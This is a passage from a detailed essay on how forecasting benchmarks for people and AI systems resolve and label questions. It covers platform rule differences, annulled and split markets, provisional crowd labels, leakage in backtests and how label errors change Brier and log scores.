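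A trade in the Kalshi experiment by Gu and colleagues shows how much this can matter. The contract was about whether the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve would hold more than 415 million barrels of oil on 1 April 2026. The reserve had held 415.44 million for weeks, but in March the government announced that it would release 172 million barrels, and by 30 March a YES share cost 12 cents. Gemini 3 had no special insight into how fast the oil would leave, but it worked out that the official weekly report gives the level as of 7 a.m. on Friday. The government had awarded the first contracts for the release only on the most recent Friday, so the next report would not reflect it. The agent bought 81 YES shares, and after the report showed 415.44 million barrels again, it sold them at 87 cents for a profit of $60.75.

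A third option is to wait for a fixed period and then read the data once. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, has a question about deaths recorded by ACLED in the Asia-Pacific region in 2026. Its rule specifies the file, the column to add up and the first and last weeks to include, and requires the resolver to read the data "no sooner than" 12 January 2027. That leaves time for late reports and still produces a final answer. But the rule sets no latest date, so a resolver who reads the file in March could get a different total from one who reads it in January.

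The rule for the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will ACLED record 10,000 or more fatalities due to battles in Yemen?* (2023) listed each filter to select on ACLED's website but gave no date for reading the result. The resolver settled the question as NO on 16 January 2024. The missing date probably did not affect the outcome, because the crowd's final forecast was 1% and a modest revision would not have raised the count to 10,000.

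ForecastBench also takes market questions from the RAND platform, so it could handle revisions to the same ACLED data inconsistently. If it imported a question like the one on Yemen, it would copy the platform's decision, and a later ACLED revision would not change the label unless the platform reopened the question. If ForecastBench's own software generated a question from the same data, it would keep updating the label as ACLED made revisions.

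A fixed reading date seems the best compromise for most purposes. It works especially well for slow or patchy data, where the first release is poor but most corrections arrive within a few months. Whichever policy a builder chooses, a backtest also needs old versions of the data. Today's FRED page shows the revised figure for May 2025, which a forecaster in June 2025 could not have seen. A backtest should instead give the forecaster figures from ALFRED, the St. Louis Fed's archive of earlier versions.

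### Two platforms, two answers

Prediction market platforms write their own rules, so two markets with nearly the same title can have different correct answers. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, give the example of daily markets on the highest temperature in New York City. Kalshi uses the weather station in Central Park, and Polymarket uses the one at LaGuardia Airport. If the high is 89°F in the park and 91°F at the airport, "90°F or above" resolves NO on Kalshi and YES on Polymarket. Each label is correct under its own platform's rules, but a benchmark builder who combined one platform's question text with the other's outcome would create a wrong label.

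In the New York case the rules are clear but different. A dispute over the Super Bowl halftime show on 8 February 2026 was less clear-cut. Both platforms had markets on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform. She danced during Bad Bunny's show. According to the law firm Steptoe, she also mouthed lyrics, but she had no microphone, played no instrument and did not audibly sing. Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear whether she was singing along.

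*Did Cardi B 'Perform' During The Super Bowl Halftime Show?*, an article in the Event Horizon newsletter, reproduces the wording of both rules. Polymarket's market would resolve YES if Cardi B "performs live and in person" during the show, but the rule did not define "performs". The resolver was to rely mainly on footage, and also on a consensus of credible reporting.

Kalshi's rule was much longer and could be read either way. It defined performing as "including dancing", but listed "Dancing or appearing on stage without singing/playing instruments" among the things that did not count as a performance. One argument for YES, printed with the article, was that this list only defined what made something "a performance", which Bad Bunny's show clearly was, and that Cardi B met the definition of "performs" by dancing in it as a guest. The argument for NO was that the rule treated guest appearances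 separately and counted them only if the guest sang or played an instrument. On that reading, the answer depended on whether she had sung, which was unclear from the footage.

Kalshi paused trading and used a rule for ambiguous cases to settle the market at the last price, paying 26 cents to holders of YES and 74 cents to holders of NO. One trader complained to the US regulator. Polymarket's market first resolved YES, and traders disputed that resolution. DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* lists the final result there as YES, which paid the full $1.

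A builder could therefore get three different results for the same halftime show. Polymarket's record gives YES, while Kalshi's gives no label under Forecast-Dojo's price thresholds. A careless script that rounds 0.26 down gives NO. A filter on trading volume would have kept both markets, since CBS News' *Dispute over Cardi B's Super Bowl cameo roils prediction markets* puts trading on the halftime performers at $47.3 million on Kalshi and $10 million on Polymarket.

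The platforms also differ in how they settle an outcome. On Polymarket, someone proposes an answer and others can challenge it before it becomes final, while Kalshi decides the answer itself. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Two Models of Event Finality*, warns against treating a Polymarket proposal and a Kalshi decision as the same step, since they come from different authorities and are challenged in different ways. A benchmark builder who copied Polymarket's answer on the night of the show would have stored a proposal still open to dispute.

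### How often platforms disagree

Gebele and Matthes come closest to measuring this. They collected 102,275 events from ten platforms, up to August 2025, and used AI models to find markets on different platforms with equivalent rules. People checked samples of the results. About 6% of the events were related to one on another platform, meaning that the two were equivalent or one implied the other. The researchers then rechecked the rules of the markets judged equivalent and compared their outcomes where available. The only mismatch they found was the New York temperature market, which the AI models and the human checker had both wrongly accepted as equivalent.

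This result is reassuring for questions with clear and matching rules, but it is not a disagreement rate for platforms in general, because the matching process had already tried to remove pairs with different rules, which are the most likely to disagree. The error analysis does not give the number of outcomes compared, so a rate cannot be calculated from the one exception. The study also leaves out sports, Metaculus and Manifold, although the last two supply questions to ForecastBench.

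Nechepurenko points out that when two contracts settle the same way, this is only weak evidence that their rules match. The contracts can have different time zones, rounding rules or policies on corrections and still agree because the situation in which they differ never arose. For example, when Central Park reaches 74°F and LaGuardia 76°F, both markets on "90°F or above" resolve NO. Someone who checked only such days would conclude that the stations were interchangeable. Nechepurenko has records of 108,638 Polymarket conditions and 152,694 ordinary Kalshi markets, but reports no comparison between the platforms because nobody has yet established which pairs have matching rules.

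Benchmark builders can't check most of their labels against a second platform. Gebele and Matthes found an equivalent elsewhere for only about 8% of Polymarket's markets and 2% of Kalshi's. Prices for equivalent markets typically differed by 2–4% even in busy markets, after allowing for trading costs. When a benchmark compares models with market prices, the baseline therefore depends partly on which platform's prices are used.

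### Rules that leave the source open

Gu and colleagues excluded the market "What will be the top AI model this month?" from their trading test. One contract would pay out if Anthropic's claude-opus-4-6-thinking was "the top-ranked AI model on Apr 30, 2026 at 10:00 AM ET". The rule did not specify whose ranking counted.

Several organisations publish rankings of AI models, and they measure different things. LM Arena ranks models by asking people to choose between two anonymous answers, while Artificial Analysis combines results from a set of tests. Gu and colleagues note that such rankings can disagree on the same day, so the contract's outcome can depend on which one Kalshi consults. They raised the problem with Kalshi, and later monthly versions of the contract specify LM Arena.

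Suppose a forecaster thinks the model has a 90% chance of leading LM Arena and a 20% chance of leading Artificial Analysis, and that Kalshi will use one of the two. If q is the chance that Kalshi uses LM Arena, the chance of a YES is

P(YES) = 0.9q + 0.2(1 − q)

The probability of YES is 62% at q = 0.6 and 34% at q = 0.2. Two forecasters who agree about the models can therefore differ by 28 percentage points because they disagree about how Kalshi tends to resolve questions. If Kalshi records NO, the forecaster who said 34% gets the better score despite knowing no more about AI.

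When a question does not specify which ranking to use, checking cannot show whether its label is right, because the rules do not require either answer. A checker can at most establish which ranking the resolver used. Specifying LM Arena removes most of the problem, but the rule must still cover ties and corrections to the leaderboard.

### Predicting the event or the ruling

The formal definition by Xu and colleagues, quoted earlier, makes the resolver's ruling the target of a forecast. Proper scores also encourage forecasters to predict that ruling. If the chance of a YES ruling is 62%, a forecaster who says 90% because they assume Kalshi will use LM Arena will score worse on average than one who says 62%, by (0.90 − 0.62)² ≈ 0.08 Brier points, however well they understand the models.

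The ruling is a reasonable target because it is the only outcome available to a benchmark and it determines what a trader gets paid. Rulings by institutions can also be important events in themselves. A bank that forecasts the first payroll estimate, for example, has good reason to care about the Bureau's methods. And some questions have no answer until somebody rules on them. Everyone who watched the halftime show saw the same dancing, but the question depended on what "perform" means, which more footage would not have settled.

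The argument for scoring forecasts against the event itself, rather than the resolver's ruling, is that most people who want forecasts will never deal with a resolver. A fruit importer who asks whether the Cavendish banana will lose its hold on world trade has no use for knowing how Metaculus administrators read an ambiguous sentence. Skill at predicting one platform's rulings may not carry over to another platform, let alone to a decision outside forecasting. That skill could also distort comparisons between people and machines, because a model trained on thousands of settled Polymarket questions could learn how that platform tends to interpret its rules, while a superforecaster who sees a question for the first time has only the text.

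Careful reading of the rules should still count as forecasting skill. Gemini 3 also traded a Kalshi contract on whether the US president would sign any executive orders between 19 and 25 April 2026. With three days left, a YES share cost 66 cents. Gemini 3's forecast for YES was only 31%, because the president had signed the order in the news on 18 April, a day too early to count. He signed none that week, and the contract resolved NO. Anyone could have made the same deduction from the published dates, without guessing what Kalshi would do. A careful reader could not have made a similar deduction from the rule on the top AI model.

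A benchmark of general forecasting ability should score forecasts against the event as the written rules define it, and leave out questions whose answer depends on the resolver's discretion. The builder should decide which questions to leave out from the rules alone, without looking at the outcome. A test of trading ability can keep questions that depend on discretion, because a trader's profit depends on the platform's rulings, but its results then describe skill on that platform.

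### What forecasters need to see

A score is fair only if the forecaster could have known what would count. Forecasters first need the full criteria, including definitions and exclusions, because a question's headline is often vaguer than its resolution rule. In 2024, ForecastBench gave people a Metaculus question about whether a politician would claim to have lost a "major election" because of a deepfake. The criteria defined that as an election in a G20 country with more than three million votes. Without this definition, which ForecastBench showed participants, a forecaster would have had to guess whether a mayor's race counted. ForecastBench also told participants that the answer would follow the Metaculus page.

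Questions need to specify their source with the same precision. Another ForecastBench question was whether the chess player Sarasadat Khademalsharieh's rating, then 2489, would be at least 1% higher on later dates, according to Wikipedia. The International Chess Federation publishes new ratings each month, and a volunteer then has to copy them to Wikipedia. If the federation raised her rating to 2515 on the first of a month and the Wikipedia page changed on the third, the question would resolve NO on the second. This is fair if the forecaster knew that Wikipedia's figure counted, which ForecastBench made clear.

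Its rule for the Abbeville temperature was less clear about timing. The question would resolve to the value on a given web page "once the data is published", which a reasonable person could take to mean the first published value, but Karger and colleagues use the latest value. Another sentence stating whether revisions count, and until when, would remove the doubt. For data that appear with a delay, the forecaster also needs to know which period is covered by the release used to resolve the question, as the oil contract showed.

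Forecasters should also know who the resolver is. The banana question's introduction mistakenly refers to Manifold, which could mislead a forecaster who considers how the resolver will handle missing export figures, though it does not affect a forecast based only on expected banana exports.

Finally, a benchmark has to use the rules that were in force when the forecaster answered. Nechepurenko notes that Kalshi spreads its rules across several records and that the current version may not have governed an earlier decision. If a builder backtested the monthly AI-model markets using the latest wording for all of them, forecasters would see LM Arena listed as the source for April 2026, although that month's rule named no source. The stored question would look clear, and a later reader could not tell that its label had depended on Kalshi's choice of source.

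## Annulled, split and unresolved questions

Some questions have no YES or NO resolution when a benchmark calculates its scores. The platform may have annulled them, a market may have split its payout between the two sides, or the event may still be undecided. Most builders leave these questions out. This keeps invented answers out of the dataset, but it can also change the mix of questions, because whether a question resolves to YES or NO often depends on what happened.

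### How often Metaculus annuls questions

Metaculus annulled 15 of the 424 questions (3.5%) in its bot tournament in the first quarter of 2025, and 30 of 327 (9.2%) in spring 2026. A team of ten professional forecasters answered some of the questions each time. Metaculus also gives a count for the professionals' questions in the second quarter of 2025.

| Tournament | Questions asked | Annulled | Share |
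|---|---|---|---|
| Bots, first quarter of 2025 | 424 | 15 | 3.5% |
| Professionals, first quarter of 2025 | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| Professionals, second quarter of 2025 | 100 | 4 | 4% |
| Bots, spring 2026 | 327 | 30 | 9.2% |
| Professionals, spring 2026 | 100 | 1 | 1% |

The comparison between professionals and bots also lost two questions in the first quarter of 2025 and three in the second because of problems matching the two tournaments.

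In spring 2026, Metaculus annulled 29 of the 227 questions that only bots answered (13%), but only one of the 100 that professionals also answered. Metaculus chose the shared questions more or less at random, so a split this uneven would occur less than once in 5,000 draws if the annulments had been independent. The professionals had three days and a comment section, which may have given staff a chance to notice and repair badly worded questions, while each bot-only question closed after an hour and a half. Alternatively, a group of similar bot-only questions may have failed together. Annulment removed only one question from the comparison between professionals and bots, but about one in eight of the questions that Metaculus uses to choose the ten bots for its bot team.

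FutureSearch, the company where Bosse and colleagues work, estimates that about 4% of its AI-written questions need annulling, with a 95% interval of 1.1% to 8.4%. The interval is wide because the expert checked only 100 questions. Three of them needed annulling, which with a uniform prior gives an estimate of (3 + 1)/(100 + 2) ≈ 3.9%.

Bosse and colleagues consider this better than Metaculus's record, but the evidence for that is weak. The interval includes Metaculus's 3.5% for early 2025, though not its 9.2% for spring 2026. The rates also measure different things, since the expert counted questions that should have no outcome, while Metaculus's figures cover the questions it annulled. If Metaculus missed some questions that it should have annulled, its true rate of unusable questions is higher than the table shows.

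### Missing data and the 2025 shutdown

Missing data is a common reason for annulment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics did not carry out its October 2025 household survey, which measures unemployment, because the US government was shut down from 1 October to 12 November. No official unemployment rate exists for October. The Bureau could still collect the October payroll count because it comes from employers' records, and published it late, along with November's.

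The effect on a forecasting question depended on its wording:

- **"Will the unemployment rate be higher in October than in September?"** This has no valid outcome if the rules require the official rate, so the platform should annul it.
- **"Will the Bureau report by 31 December that unemployment rose in October?"** This resolves NO, because the Bureau reported no such thing.
- **"Will payrolls be higher in October than in September?"** This only needs a longer wait, unless the rules set a deadline for publication.

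A good forecaster answering the second question has to consider the chance of a shutdown as well as the economy. If unemployment has a 70% chance of rising and there is an unrelated 10% chance that no figure is published, the correct forecast is 0.7 × 0.9 = 63%. The correct forecast for the first question is 70%, because that question won't count if the figure is missing.

Ambiguous rules can also prevent a clear resolution, and Metaculus dropped one of the professionals' questions in spring 2026 for this reason. When an event does not take place, such as a cancelled match, some markets return half of the payout to each side.

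### When one answer is easier to prove

Random annulments make a benchmark smaller without biasing it, but annulments do bias it when they are more likely under one answer than the other. NO is often harder to prove. If a ministry signs a contract, it will probably issue a press release, which settles the question as YES. If it signs nothing, the resolver needs a complete list of contracts to be sure, and may annul the question if the ministry doesn't publish one. But annulments can also remove YES answers, for example when a war closes the statistics office that would have recorded how bad things became.

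Let p be the share of questions whose true answer is YES, and let a₁ and a₀ be the annulment rates when the true answer is YES and NO. The share of YES among the remaining questions, p′, then follows from

p′/(1 − p′) = p/(1 − p) × (1 − a₁)/(1 − a₀)

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, each with a 30% chance of YES. One forecaster gives every question 30%, which is correct, and another gives every question 40%.

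| Questions annulled | Number left | Share of YES | Brier score at 30% | Brier score at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 30.0% | 0.210 | 0.220 |
| 9% of YES and 9% of NO | 910 | 30.0% | 0.210 | 0.220 |
| 2% of YES and 12% of NO | 910 | 32.3% | 0.219 | 0.225 |
| No YES and 50% of NO | 650 | 46.2% | 0.275 | 0.252 |

The third row has about the same overall annulment rate as the spring 2026 tournament. The better forecaster stays ahead, but the lead falls by almost half. If the platform kept every YES, it would have to annul more than about 20% of the NOs to reverse the ranking. A whole benchmark is unlikely to reach that level, but a single category might, such as questions about a secretive ministry's contracts.

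A builder can calculate the limits of this shift but can't measure it directly, because the annulled questions have no recorded answers. In spring 2026, 33% of the resolved yes/no questions in Metaculus's bot tournament came out YES. If Metaculus annulled yes/no questions at the overall rate of 9.2%, including them would make the YES share 30% if all of them were NO and 39% if all were YES. The YES share varies by more than that between seasons for other reasons, and Metaculus found that it was only 20% in the second quarter of 2025.

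When annulled questions are dropped, the best-scoring forecast is the chance of YES given that the question isn't annulled. In the last row of the table, that chance is 46%, although the event itself has a 30% chance. Few forecasters are likely to report the higher number deliberately. But annulled questions are usually missing from training data too, so a model trained on thousands of resolved questions could learn to do this without anyone noticing.

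### Three ways to treat a split market

When a market splits its payout, a benchmark builder can drop the question, store a label of 0.5, or store the fraction of a dollar that each YES share paid. The Brier formula works with fractional labels as well as with 0 and 1. Kalshi's Cardi B market paid 26 cents per YES share, and labels of 0.5 and 0.26 give very different scores. The last column shows the result if a script rounds the payout to NO.

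| Forecast | Label 0.5 | Label 0.26 | Rounded to NO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.160 | 0.026 | 0.010 |
| 26% | 0.058 | 0.000 | 0.068 |
| 50% | 0.000 | 0.058 | 0.250 |
| 90% | 0.160 | 0.410 | 0.810 |

**A label of 0.5** rewards forecasts near 50%. If 9% of the questions have this label, someone who always forecasts 50% gets an average Brier score of 0.2275 instead of 0.25, with no increase in skill. The label also encourages better forecasters to hedge. If a question has a 10% chance of annulment and otherwise a 95% chance of YES, the best forecast is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.905, or 90.5%.

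The log score also works with a fractional outcome. Paleka and colleagues write it as y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p), where p is the forecast and y the outcome. With y = 0.5, the best possible score is ln(0.5) ≈ −0.69, so every forecaster loses marks on a question nobody could have answered. Labelling a question 0.5 can therefore worsen the average log score of someone who is usually confident and right, although it improves the average Brier score of someone who always says 50%.

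**The payout** is the natural label for a test of trading ability, because it determines what a trader earns. The best forecast is then the expected payout, which is also the fair price of a YES share. A benchmark that uses market prices as a baseline can therefore favor the model if it drops split markets. Suppose each market has a 30% chance of an equal split and otherwise a 95% chance of YES. The fair price is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 81.5 cents. Among the markets that don't split, the correct forecast is 95%, and a model that gives it beats the price by an average of 0.018 Brier points. The model appears better informed than the market, but the price was lower only because it included the chance of a split.

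Using Kalshi's payout for the halftime show as a label creates another problem. The payout was the last market price, so the market's closing forecast automatically gets a perfect score, and every other forecast is scored only on its distance from that price.

**Dropping the question** is the best choice for a benchmark of general forecasting ability, because the builder does not have to invent an outcome. The builder should publish the number of dropped questions and keep the forecasts, so that others can recalculate the scores with every dropped question set to YES, and then to NO. If the ranking stays the same in both cases, dropping the questions probably did not change it. Dropping only works if the resolver recognises that a question is invalid, and AI resolvers sometimes fail to do so.

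Even annulling a question affects a leaderboard. Metaculus ranks its bots by the sum of their peer scores, which compare each forecaster with the others on the same question and average zero. An annulled question adds nothing to the sum, just as an average forecast would, so a bot that had found something the others missed gets no credit for it.

### Scoring questions that are still open

An open question may well resolve cleanly, but perhaps not for years. ForecastBench originally used the previous day's crowd forecast as a provisional label and scored forecasts against it until the platform resolved the question.

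Karger and colleagues defend the method by arguing that crowd forecasts tend to approach the truth as the resolution date nears, and that it lets the benchmark use every market question, open or resolved. The method also has a statistical advantage if the crowd's probability is correct, because the provisional score then equals the part of the expected Brier score that forecasters can influence, and so ranks them correctly without the luck of a single outcome.

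The argument fails when a forecaster knows more than the crowd. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening but the crowd forecasts 30%. One system researches the question and forecasts 50%, while another copies the crowd.

| Scoring method | Forecast of 50% | Copied forecast of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional label, crowd still at 30% | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Provisional label, crowd now at 50% | 0.00 | 0.04 |
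| Final outcome, on average | 0.25 | 0.29 |

A provisional label scores forecasts on an unresolved question against the crowd's later opinion. The easiest way to score well is to copy the crowd's current opinion, and a forecaster whose research leads them to disagree scores worse until the crowd comes to agree or the question resolves. Paleka and colleagues point out that a system can easily match this standard by looking up the market price. They suggest measuring how far a forecaster beats the crowd instead, so that models could see the price openly, as human forecasters can.

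Provisional labels also make unadjusted scores hard to compare. Suppose the crowd correctly gives each question in a set a 30% chance. A perfect forecaster would then average 0 on the open questions and 0.21 on the resolved ones. Its overall average would be 0.042 if 80% of its questions were still open, but 0.168 if only 20% were. A recently added system could therefore look much better than an old one only because fewer of its questions had resolved.

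Under the original rules, a system could benefit from leaving a market question blank, because the software filled in the crowd forecast from the day forecasts were due, which would usually get a good provisional score. Karger and colleagues acknowledged that some might find this too generous, but they didn't want to give an advantage to systems that just scraped the market websites. Dominus reports that missing forecasts now count as 50%, and that a model needs forecasts for at least 95% of questions to appear on the leaderboard.

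ForecastBench's main leaderboard no longer seems to use provisional labels. In August 2026 there were three leaderboards. The preliminary one covers only dataset questions, so the issue does not arise there. For the tournament leaderboard, which supplies the scores in the institute's comparison with superforecasters, Dominus reproduced the superforecasters' market score from resolved questions alone. They had forecast 90 market questions in July 2024, of which 57 had resolved. On those 57, their average Brier score was 0.0173 lower than the market's. The leaderboard adds this difference to the average difficulty of all market questions, 0.0769, and converts the result to the Brier Index:

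(1 − √(0.0769 − 0.0173)) × 100 ≈ 75.6

The published score was also 75.6. If the other 33 questions had counted, the two figures would probably differ, since a change of only 0.001 in the average Brier score moves the index by 0.2 points. Dominus also found that none of the 2,987 difficulty estimates for market questions on this leaderboard changed over five days. Estimates based on crowd forecasts for open questions would have changed from day to day. The same check is inconclusive for the third leaderboard, the baseline, because its different method of estimating difficulty changes every value daily. The institute plans to retire the baseline leaderboard.

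Copying the market still helps on the tournament leaderboard, but it no longer earns a perfect score. ForecastBench's own baseline models had a median index of 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 when the prompt included it. Dominus calculated that submitting that price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Some outside entries stay very close to the market. One anonymous system, red-lizard, was within half a percentage point of the price on 67% of its forecasts, though this does not prove that it copied the price.

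### Questions that resolve early

Leaving out unresolved questions removes the reward for agreeing with the crowd, but it biases the scored set towards events that happen early. Many questions can resolve YES at any time before the deadline but can't resolve NO until it passes.

Suppose a live benchmark has 50 questions with a one-year deadline and 50 with a ten-year deadline. Each has a 20% chance of YES, spread evenly over its period. After two years, ten of the short questions have resolved YES and 40 have resolved NO. About two of the long questions have resolved YES, and the other 48 are still open. Of the 52 resolved questions, 12 are YES, or 23%, although every question had a 20% chance.

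ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment removes part of this bias, because the market also gave the early events low probabilities. But it still favours forecasters who lean towards YES. If the market gave one of the early events 20% and a forecaster gave it 30%, the forecaster beats the market by 0.64 − 0.49 = 0.15 Brier points. With the same probabilities, the forecaster would lose to the market by 0.09 − 0.04 = 0.05 on each long question that ends in NO, but those losses won't appear for another eight years.

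The bias can also differ between people and machines. *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasting, notes that the superforecasters answered a fixed set of questions once, in mid-2024, while newer AI systems answer different ones. By August 2026, the superforecasters' questions had been open for two years, while the first questions given to a system that entered in May 2026 had been open for three months. The newer system's resolved questions were therefore more likely to be ones that had short deadlines or resolved YES before their deadlines.

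A backtest that includes only resolved questions can give away answers. All the questions in the dataset by Halawi and colleagues resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" A model can infer from those dates that the answer is YES, without any information about Sudan, because the question could not resolve NO until 2036.

Paleka and colleagues found that such questions make up at least 3.8% of the dataset by Halawi and colleagues and at least 10% of the one by Tao and colleagues. If a model would otherwise average a Brier score of 0.20 on these questions, getting all of them exactly right would improve its overall score by at least 0.0076 on the first dataset and 0.02 on the second. By comparison, GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 Mini were 0.006 apart in FutureSearch's test of several models on its own questions, scoring 0.149 and 0.155.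 The ranking would not change if every model used the clue equally well, but a model first has to know or guess that it is taking a backtest, and some are probably better at this than others.

Paleka and colleagues propose keeping a question only if every possible answer could have been verified by the date of the test, which would exclude the Sudan question from any backtest before 2036. Applying this rule requires knowing the original deadline and allowing enough time after it for the data to appear. A question about banana exports in 2034 can't be confirmed as NO on 1 January 2035 if the trade figures come out that summer. The rule produces a smaller dataset with fewer long-range questions. Metaculus's bot tournaments largely avoid the problem by asking about events that should resolve within the season or soon after it.

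A live benchmark could also use the rule if its operators waited until a question's deadline to count it, even when the event had already happened. In the example with 100 questions, only the 50 short ones would count after two years, and 20% of them would be YES, which is the correct share. ForecastBench could publish this score alongside its current one, though the new score would leave out some correct outcomes for several years.

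Checking the deadline does not help if the builder wrote the questions after the events. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a company that closes in early 2025. A forecaster in 2024 could reasonably have been asked about its third-quarter 2025 revenue, and the correct answer would be zero. But someone writing questions from later news articles is unlikely to think of this question, because the press has stopped covering the company.

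News reports also mostly cover events that happened, and often include details that nobody would have asked about beforehand. One question in a dataset by Dai and colleagues was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Either answer could be verified soon afterwards, so the question passes the deadline test, but its wording suggests that somebody had already found the body. Paleka and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of the dataset's questions are too specific in this way, though they call this judgement subjective. They also found that even weak classifiers could answer over 80% of its yes/no questions correctly.

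## How wrong labels change accuracy scores

Every question that isn't annulled has a label of YES or NO, and some of these labels are wrong. If a forecaster gives a 5% probability to an event that does not happen, the Brier score is 0.0025 with the correct label and 0.9025 with the wrong one. The effect on a ranking is harder to calculate, because the same wrong label worsens some forecasters' scores, by different amounts, and improves others.

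### Labels flipped at random

Suppose a resolver flips each label with probability e, regardless of the question or the forecasts. A forecast f then meets the correct outcome o with probability 1 − e and the opposite outcome with probability e, so its expected score is

(1 − e)(f − o)² + e(f − (1 − o))²

The two squares always add up to f² + (1 − f)², which equals 2(f − ½)² + ½. If B is the expected score with correct labels, the expression becomes

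measured score = (1 − 2e)B + e[2(f − ½)² + ½]

The first term shrinks every difference in accuracy between forecasters, multiplying it by 0.92 when 4% of labels are flipped. The second term is a penalty that grows with the forecast's confidence and doesn't depend on what happened. It rises from e/2 for a forecast of 50% to e for a forecast of 0% or 100%. With 4% of labels flipped, a forecaster who always gave 100% to what really happened would therefore average 0.04 instead of 0, or 80 instead of 100 on the Brier Index.

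Two forecasters predict a set of events, none of which happens. One gives each event a 5% probability, and the more cautious one gives each 15%.

| Labels flipped | Forecast of 5% | Forecast of 15% | Lead of the better forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | 0.0225 | 0.020 |
| 2% | 0.0205 | 0.0365 | 0.016 |
| 4% | 0.0385 | 0.0505 | 0.012 |
| 10% | 0.0925 | 0.0925 | 0 |
| 15% | 0.1375 | 0.1275 | −0.010 |

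When 4% of the labels are wrong, the better forecaster's lead has fallen by 0.008. Shrinkage accounts for 0.0016 of the drop, and the penalty for confidence accounts for the other 0.0064. At 10% the two forecasters tie, and above that the worse one scores better.

The tie comes at 10% because that is halfway between the two forecasts. When none of the events happen, the share of YES labels is simply e, and the score favours whoever is closer to it. More generally, if events have a true chance p of happening, the share labelled YES is

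p′ = (1 − 2e)p + e

and the expected measured score is p′(1 − p′) + (f − p′)². The Brier score is still proper, but it now rewards honest forecasts of the label. Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, describes the same problem in weather forecasting, where instruments and observers make mistakes. Proper scores favour good forecasts of the observations over good forecasts of the truth, so they can put the worse forecaster first.

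The example overstates the better forecaster's lead, because in practice a few unlikely events do happen. If each event has a 5% chance, the forecast of 5% is exactly right, but it leads by only 0.010 when every label is correct. Flipping 4% of the labels cuts the lead to 0.003, and flipping about 5.6% produces a tie.

Random flips do much less harm when two forecasters are equally confident. Suppose both always give 90% to the side they favour, and one is right 80% of the time and the other 70%. With correct labels, their Brier scores are 0.17 and 0.25. Because their confidence is the same, flipping 4% of labels only shrinks the expected gap from 0.080 to 0.074, and no flip rate below 50% would reverse their expected order.

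These are expected values, and the number of flips varies in a small test. In a test with 25 events that did not happen, three wrong labels are enough to put the 15% forecast ahead. At a flip rate of 4%, the chance of three or more wrong labels is about 8%.

The formula also limits how common random flips can be. If a fraction e of labels is flipped at random, forecasters who can't predict the flips have an expected Brier score of at least e(1 − e). Dominus found that on 3,175 resolved ForecastBench questions, the market price on the day forecasts were due had an average Brier score of 0.0767. A uniform flip rate above about 8.4% would make a score that low very unlikely. The overall error rate could be higher if wrong labels are concentrated in certain questions, because scores on the rest can then be nearly perfect.

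### The log score and confident forecasts

When a benchmark labels an event as having happened and it did not, the Brier score of a forecast with probability f worsens by 1 − 2f, which is at most 1. The log score worsens by ln((1 − f)/f), which has no upper limit and is about 4.6 for a forecast of 1%.

One wrong label can therefore dominate an average. A forecaster who gives a 1% chance to each of 100 events that don't happen has an average log score of −0.010 if all the labels are correct and −0.056 if one is wrong. A forecaster who gives each event a 0.1% chance goes from −0.001 to −0.070 with the same error, and so scores worse than the first forecaster instead of better.

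Flipped labels change rankings only slightly more easily under the log score than under the Brier score. Forecasts of 1% and 5% tie at a flip rate of 2.5% under the log score and 3% under the Brier score. Forecasts of 0.1% and 1% tie at about 0.4% and 0.55%, respectively. The two scores differ more in how far a single flip can move the average.

Many benchmark builders reduce the effect of wrong labels by clipping, which means replacing forecasts beyond a chosen limit with the limit itself. With limits of 5% and 95%, a forecast of 1% counts as 5%, so it scores −3.00 instead of −4.61 if the label is wrongly flipped to YES. The flip rate e is a natural choice for the lower limit because, under random flips, the chance of a YES label is always between e and 1 − e.

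However, clipping hides real skill at the extremes. A forecaster who can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk gets no credit for it. Honest reporting still gives the best expected score, but two forecasts beyond the same limit now score the same. Clipping also doesn't remove the penalty for confidence within the limits. At e = 4%, clipping at 4% changes neither the forecast of 5% nor the one of 15%.

Measurement error similarly worsens the scores of forecasts of quantities. *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models* (Naveau and Bessac, 2018) considers a normal forecast with standard deviation σ and a measurement error with variance ω². Its formulas imply that the error worsens the expected log score by ω²/(2σ²). Halving σ quadruples this penalty, no matter how accurately the forecast is centered.

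### Errors that favour one answer

Resolvers often make one kind of mistake more than the other. An AI resolver that finds no news report may conclude that nothing happened, as in the sanctions question described by Bosse and colleagues. Weather records can also miss events. *Incorporating misclassification error in skill assessment* lists tornado spotting as one source of observation errors, and a tornado that nobody sees can be recorded as no tornado.

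Let r₁ be the chance that an event that happened gets a NO, and r₀ the chance that one that did not happen gets a YES. The share labelled YES is then

p′ = p(1 − r₁) + (1 − p)r₀

The table compares three sets of mistakes with the same label error rate. Each event has a 30% chance of happening. One forecaster correctly predicts 30%, and the other is biased towards NO and predicts 20%.

| Labels | Share of YES | Brier score at 30% | Brier score at 20% |
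|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 30.0% | 0.210 | 0.220 |
| 6% wrong, flipped at random | 32.4% | 0.220 | 0.234 |
| 6% wrong, all false YESes | 36.0% | 0.234 | 0.256 |
| 6% wrong, all false NOs | 24.0% | 0.186 | 0.184 |

In the last row, the resolver misses one event in five, and the forecaster who leans towards NO takes the lead. Both scores are also better than they would be with correct labels, because a set with fewer YES labels is easier to predict, so an improvement in average scores is not evidence that the labels have become more accurate. For this pair of forecasters, random flips instead widen the true lead from 0.010 to 0.015, because they move the share of YES labels towards 50% and away from the lower forecast.

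To predict how label errors affect a ranking, a reader needs to know how many are false NOs and how many are false YESes, as well as the overall error rate.

### Errors that forecasters share with the resolver

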